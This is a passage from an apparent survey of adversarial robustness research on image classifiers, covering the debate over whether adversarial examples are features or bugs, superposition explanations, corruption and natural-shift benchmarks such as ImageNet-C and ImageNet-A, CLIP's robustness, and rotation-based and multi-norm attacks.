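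They concluded that training a network only for accuracy does not favour ears over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well. Developers who want a network to use the features people use must therefore design training to favour them, for example through adversarial training. In Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*, Ilyas adds that the resulting loss of accuracy is not necessarily bad, because the lower figure may be a more realistic estimate of how well a network recognises images in the way people do.

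### The replies of 2019

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelled-image experiment. However, Wang and Horne (2020) report in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* that they could not match the published accuracy on the non-robust images, even after a careful search over training settings.

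Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the small changes contain faint traces of robust features. Goh trained a classifier on only ten provably robust features, taken from a simple linear model. With random targets it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%, and possibly a larger share than this simple classifier could detect. With next-class targets it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the second version of the experiment.

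Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the attack is not needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained on those pictures classified real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concludes that this is a form of distillation, in which the labels pass on information about the network that produced them.

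Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this description but say that it supports their case. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green, the wrong label still teaches a second network that green suggests frogs. The second network must be learning something useful on real images, or it would fail the test. This is a fair answer, but Wallace's result still limits what high accuracy after training on wrong labels can prove, because the useful cue in Wallace's experiments may be visible. Only the next-class experiment, in which learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers on real images, shows that the cue lies in the tiny changes.

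### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples without useful features. The attack uses the target network $f$ and ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design, trained from different random starting points. It looks for a small change that minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

where $t$ is the wrong class and $y$ the right one. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten on the right class. At a budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples transferred 52.1% of the time.

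Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A network trained on the new examples classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class, so it had learned nothing about the real classes from the changes. A network trained on PGD examples classified 23.7% correctly and assigned 40.4% to the next class. It still relied on the visible picture more often than the hidden cue, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found with a different attack. Networks can learn from brittle patterns, but whether they rely on those patterns more than on visible ones depends on how the attacker makes the examples.

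A second construction produces adversarial examples without relying on brittle patterns in the data. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data but became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels, in line with the theory that links memorised noise to a high Lipschitz constant.

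Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule out errors of this kind. They claim that fixing such errors won't be enough, because attacks on useful but brittle patterns would remain.

To measure how common each type is, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of a network from different random starts. They measured how much an attack on the original network changed the copies' average prediction, then divided that change by the typical difference in prediction between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack shifts the copies' predictions about as much as a real change of class would, so it has changed a feature that the networks share. A score near 0 means that the attack exploits a flaw specific to the original network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial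 bug.

On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks at small budgets, while larger budgets mostly produced changes to shared features. Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured adversarial examples, 85.7% of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label, while 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label. Adversarial training protected against both bugs and changes to shared features, and attackers needed a budget of about 32/255 to reliably change the features that a robust CIFAR-10 network uses.

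### Training sets rebuilt from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the brittle patterns from the data. Let $g(x)$ be the list of values in a network's last layer before the output. For each training image $x$, they used gradient descent to alter an unrelated image until its last-layer values matched $g(x)$, then gave it the label of $x$. If $g$ comes from an adversarially trained network, the rebuilt image should contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks limited by $L_2$ length.

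| Training images | Training method | Unaltered | Attacked, 0.25 | Attacked, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt through a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt through an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images made an ordinarily trained model somewhat robust, so the data must be part of the cause. But the robustness is limited. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a budget of 8/255, training on rebuilt images gave only 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their measure shows that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, which would explain much of this gap.

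In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used rebuilt images to question whether the brittle patterns are real features. They reasoned that a real feature should help under any method of learning. They therefore trained networks on both kinds of rebuilt image, with labels and with three methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise, as diffusion models do. They then tested how well a simple classifier could predict the class from what each network had learned.

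In supervised learning, which trains with labels, the non-robust images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, gave 64.5% of the accuracy of the original photographs. With a diffusion model, they gave only 14.1%. The robust images gave 88.0% in supervised learning and 86.1% with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning. They also found that adversarial examples made for one learning method hardly fool networks trained by another.

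This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues without refuting it. Li and colleagues extracted their non-robust features from networks trained with labels, which favours training with labels. A pattern can also predict the class without helping much to fill in a missing patch. But if the patterns were as basic to photographs as edges and colours, they should have remained more useful when the training method changed. The result suggests that the training task, as well as the data, determines which brittle patterns a network uses.

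### Interference between overlapping features

A newer explanation looks for the weakness in how a network stores its features. Suppose that a layer holds $d$ numbers and represents each feature by a direction in the resulting $d$-dimensional space. Only $d$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but a network can store many more features if it lets their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ of length one and strength $a_i$, the network reads the strength of feature $j$ as

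$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose each one overlaps with "truck" by 0.1. An ordinary picture with three of them at full strength shifts the truck reading by at most 0.3. An attacker who activates 400 of them at a strength of 0.05, each with the right sign, shifts it by 2.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks that had to name the class with the most evidence in a list of numbers. They could recompute the true answer after any change, so they knew which attacks were genuine. When the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, the changes PGD found closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had a dimension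 for every class, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial example.

Interference can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. With independent inputs, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the inputs made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

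The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and tested whether overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it did not target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Without the extra layer, it was 0.14 under light weight decay and 0.79 under heavy weight decay, which compressed the network's internal representation into about six dimensions. Overlap between classes thus explains attacks well only when the representation has few dimensions, although features in earlier layers may also overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

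Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ImageNet networks, they measured superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of a network from 126 to 351.

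Gorton and Lewis can think of no other reason why robust networks should be easier to rebuild, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues provides one. A network that has learned to ignore brittle patterns has fewer features to represent, so its activity is simpler and its features overlap less. The drop in superposition would then result from robustness rather than cause it.

Much of the other evidence fits both explanations. Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelled-image experiment as showing that the attack activates mixtures of useful features, so a new network can learn from them. The measure used by Crawford and colleagues does not distinguish between the explanations either, because networks with the same pattern of overlaps would also be vulnerable to the same attack.

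A better test would reduce the overlap in a real image network while keeping its training data and clean accuracy the same. If interference causes the vulnerability, attacks should then need larger changes to succeed, whereas if brittle patterns in the photographs cause it, the network should remain about as vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real network, and the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues are no substitute because their data contained no brittle patterns.

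Researchers could also follow a single pattern under attack. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature's robustness depends on the data and the permitted changes, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on the direction that represents it. If an attack reversed the pattern inside a classifier but a separate detector still recognised it, that would be evidence for interference.

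### What robust training changes inside a network

Adversarial training leaves a network with features that people find easier to recognise. Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's last-layer values matched those of a chosen photograph. The result resembled the photograph when the network was adversarially trained but not when it was an ordinary one, so very different pictures can produce similar last-layer values in an ordinary network. Gorton and Lewis also cite a 2019 study by Engstrom and others, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, as evidence that single units in robust networks correspond to concepts people understand.

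The gradients change too. In a robust network, the pixel changes that would most affect the answer tend to trace parts of the object, whereas in an ordinary network they look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues derived a version of this effect for two classes with Gaussian distributions, where the best classifier weights each coordinate by its class average divided by its variance. Under a small attack budget, robust training behaves as if each variance $\sigma^2$ were

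$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows.

In a two-coordinate example, the class averages are ±1 with variance 1 in the first coordinate, and ±0.1 with variance 0.01 in the second. Ordinary training gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 10. The gradient then points almost entirely along the second coordinate, although the class averages differ mainly in the first. A change of length 0.2 along the gradient is enough to cancel a typical score. With $1/\lambda = 0.25$, the weights become 0.69 and 0.33, and the gradient points mostly from one class towards the other. A change of the same length now removes only about a fifth of a typical score. Clean accuracy falls from 92% to 85%, because the second coordinate was a good predictor and now contributes less to the score.

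Robust features can help with tasks they weren't trained for. In neural style transfer, a program repaints one picture in the style of another by matching values inside a network. This worked well with VGG, an older network, but failed with the more modern ResNets. Reiichiro Nakano, another contributor to the *Distill* discussion, found that it works with an adversarially trained ResNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues then measured how far small changes could move each layer's values, and found that the early layers of VGG are almost as stable as those of the robust ResNet.

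The benefits do not extend to every kind of change. Wang and Horne trained networks on the robust images of Ilyas and colleagues, then rotated the test pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. These networks did worse than networks trained on ordinary photographs, even when they were designed to handle rotation. This is consistent with the definition of a robust feature, which is robust only to a stated set of changes. A robust network may also ignore too many differences between images. Communications of the ACM describes work by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and others in which completely different images led to the same prediction, a problem that seemed to be worse in adversarially trained networks.

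Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to a new task with fewer images, and robust training can be worth the loss of accuracy for this purpose. Hadi Salman and others reported in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) that robust networks often did better than ordinary ones after adaptation, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. They compared networks trained on the same photographs. Many developers now start from models trained on far larger collections, and the result does not show that robust ImageNet networks would do better than those models.

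## Corrupted and naturally shifted images

Researchers test whether adversarial training also helps with shifted images by either corrupting existing test images, for instance with artificial fog, or collecting new ones.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five levels of severity. There are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects, including low contrast and JPEG compression. Developers may train on other distortions but are asked not to train on these. The corruptions are the same for every network, so the test measures average performance under each corruption rather than the worst case.

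Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and its average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on undamaged images, so it measures how much the damage adds.

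The two scores can disagree. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's average error from 43.5% to 80%, and that of the newer ResNet-50 from 23.9% to 62%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 62/80, or 78%, which is better than AlexNet's 100%. Its relative corruption error is slightly worse than AlexNet's, at 104%, because the corruption added 38.1 points to ResNet-50's error and 36.5 to AlexNet's. The real results were similar, with ResNet-50 scoring an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Years of better network designs had reduced errors on corrupted images mainly by reducing errors on all images. Some later designs improved on both scores, and the large ResNeXt-101 reached 62.2% and 80.1%.

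### From errors in noise to nearby adversarial examples

Random noise and adversarial changes look like separate problems, because a network can withstand a great deal of one and very little of the other. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that both expose the same errors. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images a network gets right from those it gets wrong. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies. The $L_2$ distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

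$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. The formula is the same too, but there the flat boundary was the worst case in a proof, and here it is an assumption about the network.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54, from the original, which is 24 times as far. With only three values per image, the noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. In high dimensions, a network can therefore be right about 99% of noisy copies and still have an error much closer to the original than those copies are. Reducing the error rate on noisy copies from one in a hundred to one in a million would only double the distance to the nearest error,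 to 0.48.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most images, the nearest error PGD could find was about as far away as the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted. The formula is less reliable for single images. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024.

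A theorem gives a stronger result if the attacker starts from a noisy copy of an image instead of the original. If a network misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A network that makes some errors in noise must therefore have adversarial examples near most noisy images. For clean images, this link has been observed but not proved, and it can fail. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small pixel changes but is 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had learned to round pixels to black or white, which does not remove large changes.

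Training on noisy images doesn't remove the errors either. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. Adversarial training leaves a similar gap between training and test accuracy on attacked images.

Ford and colleagues suggest testing new defences on noisy images as an easy check. Several defences that had only masked their gradients did no better in Gaussian noise than an undefended network. However, a defence can pass this kind of test and still be vulnerable to attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attacks have defeated, made a network's predictions change about 41% less often between successive, slightly altered versions of a picture.

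### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

The connection with noise does not extend to every corruption. On the most severe loss of contrast in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the test, Ford and colleagues measured 85.7% accuracy for an ordinary network and 55.3% for an adversarially trained one. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for an explanation in spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe gradual changes and high frequencies describe fine detail. Noise adds a lot of fine detail and blur removes it, while fog and low contrast mostly affect the low frequencies.

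The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities. The last row shows mCE, where lower is better, using the ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
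| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 92.4% | 96.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Average, all corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| mCE | 100 | 108 | 98 | 64 |

Adversarial training raises average accuracy but worsens the mCE, because the mCE divides the error on each corruption by the baseline's error. For shot noise, the error falls from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.53. For brightness, it rises from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.55. The change on brightness affects fewer images but moves the mCE far more. Most of the loss on brightness comes from the robust network's lower clean accuracy. The loss on fog is a real weakness, since fog lowers the robust network's accuracy by 15 points and the ordinary network's by 6.

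To test the frequency explanation, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced sensitivity to high frequencies and slightly increased it at the lowest. When they added strong noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two. A network that filtered fine detail out of its input showed a similar pattern, doing better on blur and worse on fog. It averaged 83.0% accuracy with an mCE of 89, so simple filtering did better on this benchmark than adversarial training.

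Networks rely on fine detail because it helps them classify ordinary photographs. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images containing only high frequencies. These images look almost blank to a person, but accuracy still exceeded 50%. Removing high frequencies doesn't protect a network from an attacker, however, because the attacker can find errors at other frequencies. When PGD was used against the adversarially trained network, more of its changes were in low frequencies.

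The explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, expecting it to cope better with fog. Its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, which carry most of a photograph's content.

The best results in the table come from AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations that its developers chose to raise clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast transformations because they overlapped with the test corruptions, and AutoAugment still helped with nearly every corruption. But the benefits of training on corrupted images can be very specific to the corruption used. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images, and it was 57% accurate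 on the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise themselves, but 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which have the same noise plus light JPEG compression.

### Effective robustness on new photographs

Artificial corruptions are convenient, but most differences between photographs are harder to describe. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including several collections of unmodified pictures. ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure for collecting ImageNet's test photographs, ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and two others consist of video frames.

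Networks that do better on ImageNet nearly always do better on these collections too. An improved score on new photographs may therefore show only that a network is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve $\beta$ to the results of 78 networks trained in the usual way. For a given accuracy on the standard test, $\beta$ predicts the accuracy on the shifted one. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

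$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

If ordinary networks with 76% standard accuracy usually score 64% on the new photographs, a network that scores 76% and 67% has an effective robustness, $\rho$, of 3 points. Training could also raise $\rho$ while making a network worse on both tests, so a second measure, relative robustness, is the change in accuracy on shifted images compared with the same network without the special training. A useful method should improve both measures.

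Adversarially trained networks rarely managed this. They did best on video, where the test takes the worst prediction among a frame and its near neighbours. This resembles a small attack, except that the changes occur naturally during filming. On one video collection, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5. Their predictions varied less from frame to frame, but an ordinary network still had higher worst-frame accuracy. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness had almost no correlation with resistance to PGD (−0.05) and only a weak correlation with resistance to corruptions (0.24).

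ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, was an exception. On this dataset, one adversarially trained network with extra denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. AdvProp, which had raised accuracy on ordinary photographs, also helped. Protection against small pixel changes can therefore help with a large change of style, even though it does little for a new set of ordinary photographs.

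More training data was the only change that helped across several natural shifts, and in 2020 it helped only a little. The best large-data network reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. A network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23, so quantity alone was not enough. Training on 1/2 or 1/32 of ImageNet changed accuracy but not effective robustness. These results suggested that the variety of the data mattered more than its size.

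### CLIP

The following year, Alec Radford and others at OpenAI obtained much larger gains without any worst-case objective. They trained their model, CLIP, on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no labelled ImageNet photographs.

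The largest CLIP model and ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet network, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. On ImageNet-R, the scores were 88.9% and 37.7%, and on ImageNetV2, where the shift is much subtler, they were 70.1% and 64.3%. But CLIP has very little resistance to small adversarial changes unless it is also trained to resist them. Neither robustness to natural shifts nor adversarial robustness guarantees the other.

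CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet networks in several ways, so researchers disagreed about the cause of its robustness. One possibility was that CLIP had never been fitted to ImageNet. When Radford and others trained a final layer for CLIP on ImageNet labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points while average accuracy on the shifted collections fell slightly. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Alex Fang and others (2022) then separately tested the effects of the training set's size, its variety, the use of language in training and at test time, and the matching objective. The training set's variety explained most of the gain in robustness, and language contributed little or nothing.

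That left open whether varied data teaches a network to handle unfamiliar pictures or just makes fewer pictures unfamiliar, since the internet is full of drawings and ImageNet contains few. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and others tested this in two studies. In the first, they removed the training pictures that most resembled the test pictures, and a CLIP model trained on the rest kept most of its advantage. In the second, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they kept only natural photographs, removing whole styles such as drawings and paintings, and performance on those styles fell substantially. CLIP generalises beyond near-copies of its training pictures, but much of its success on sketches and renditions depends on having seen such pictures in training.

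### ImageNet-A

A test can also look like a severe natural shift because of how its designers chose the pictures. For ImageNet-A, Dan Hendrycks and others collected labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other websites and kept only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The "A" stands for adversarial, but the pictures are unaltered, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The set covers 200 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

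Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each further percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The filter had selected pictures that were hard for one generation of networks, and later networks did not make all the same mistakes. The same thing happened in language processing. SWAG, a test of common-sense reasoning, used questions filtered against existing models, the best of which scored 59%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, a point above a human expert.

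CLIP reached 77.1% on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.7% for ResNet-101. That gap exaggerates the difference in general robustness, because ResNet-101 is closely related to the network used to filter the images. In 2022 CoCa, a larger image-text model from Google, scored 90.2%. ImageNet-A was largely solved by then, so it leaves little room to distinguish between the best later models.

### When adversarial training helps under a shift

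Most of this evidence comes from photographs, and adversarial training may be more useful on other kinds of data. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on clear recordings of single birds and tested them on continuous recordings from microphones left outdoors, with overlapping songs and background noise. They scored each network from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked recordings that contain a species above those that do not, averaged over species. Across seven test collections, adversarial training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The second network improved from 0.25 to 0.32 on a particularly noisy collection but stayed at 0.68 on the easiest.

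The networks did not become robust. They had trained against a one-step attack with a budget of 0.1, and ten-step attacks on the output at half that budget left every network with a robustness score below 0.01, where 1 means unaffected. Adversarial training seems to have worked as data augmentation, much as AdvProp does for images. The method also perturbs the network's weights during training, and the main comparison switches both perturbations on or off together, so it does not show which one helped. Gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.75 for two versions of the method, but with only seven collections, neither correlation is statistically significant by the usual standard.

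The results of adversarial training also depend on the network it starts from. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 ways of adapting pretrained image networks to six small image collections. Training used attacks of at most 4/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm, and the tests added $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks and 11 common corruptions. The best network overall was a large convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image), pretrained with labels on a large version of ImageNet and then adapted with TRADES. Networks that had already been adversarially trained did best only when developers could do little further training. On two collections, the best networks exceeded 80% accuracy on every kind of test.

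Accuracy on one kind of test predicted accuracy on the others well, with an average correlation of about 0.80. But better networks tend to do better on every test, and the study did not follow Taori and colleagues' recommendation to subtract the effect of general accuracy. All the damage to the images was also artificial, so the study does not show how well the networks would perform on photographs from a new source.

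Adversarial training can make a network more dependent on misleading features. In many pictures of water birds, for example, the background is water, and a classifier that relies on the background fails when a water bird stands on land. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that training against $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacks increases reliance on misleading features. Training against $L_\infty$ attacks does so only if the misleading feature has a larger scale than the real one.

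*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that $L_\infty$ attacks can also reduce this reliance. In a simplified example, the bird contributes 1 unit of evidence for the correct class, and the background contributes 1.5 units for whichever class it suggests. If the background suggests the correct class in 75% of pictures, its average contribution to that class is $(0.75 - 0.25) \times 1.5 = 0.75$. An $L_\infty$ attack that takes 0.25 from each feature leaves 0.75 for the bird and 0.5 for the background. The background falls from 75% of the bird's contribution to 67%, so the classifier relies on it less. If the background suggests the correct class in 95% of pictures, the same attack reduces its average contribution from 1.35 to 1.10. The background then rises from 135% of the bird's contribution to 147%, so the classifier relies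 on it more.

An $L_2$ attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight. A classifier gives an unreliable background less weight than its average contribution alone would justify, so the attack removes a larger fraction of the bird's evidence than of the background's. Wang and colleagues confirmed the general pattern using linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. Whether adversarial training would help on a real image collection depends on how easily a network can learn the genuine feature compared with the misleading one, and this comparison is hard to measure in photographs.

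## Attacks outside the agreed limits

Unlike fog or a new camera, an attacker searches for a network's mistakes and need not stay inside the norm ball used in training. The ball is a poor approximation of the set of changes that make no difference to a person. For example, nobody will notice if a picture shifts one pixel to the left, but wherever a black area meets a white one, the shift changes a pixel by the full brightness range, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. Researchers have therefore tried wider sets of changes to see whether protection against small pixel changes carries over.

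### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width and height. An angle and two shifts fully describe such a change, so they could try 775 combinations on each image and count it as correct only if the network got every version right. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 92.6% accuracy to 2.8% on this test, and an ImageNet network from 76.0% to 31.4%. A CIFAR-10 network still scored only 6.6% when a black border kept the whole picture in view, so losing the edges of the image does not explain the failures.

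Such attacks take little skill. A single random rotation and shift cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 60.9%, and the worst of ten random tries cut it to 20.1%. Following the gradient for 200 steps only cut it to 62.7%, because the loss has many local maxima across angles and shifts, and the search gets stuck at a low one. An evaluator who relied on gradients, the standard tool for pixel attacks, would have overstated this network's robustness by about 60 points.

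The table shows accuracy under the full search for networks trained in different ways.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ pixel changes | 1.2% | 6.0% | not tested |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst of ten, with voting | 98% | 82% | 56% |

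Adversarial training against pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotations on CIFAR-10 and did serious harm on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues got much better results by applying the same min–max idea to rotations. They drew ten random versions of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training but did not reduce clean accuracy on ImageNet. Voting, in which the network classifies several randomly transformed copies and returns the most common label, added a little more protection.

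### How resisting one change can weaken another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that two kinds of robustness can be mutually exclusive. They used the artificial two-class problem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which one reliable feature usually equals the label and thousands of weak features are each slightly correlated with it. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget can change every feature a little, while an attacker with an $L_1$ budget, which limits the total size of the changes, can change one feature a lot.

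When the $L_\infty$ attacker reverses the weak features of an example of class +1, the reliable feature still points to +1 but the weak ones now point to −1. When the $L_1$ attacker flips the reliable feature of an example of class −1, the reliable feature also points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The two attacked examples have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Any classifier's error rates under the two attacks must therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than ignoring the input.

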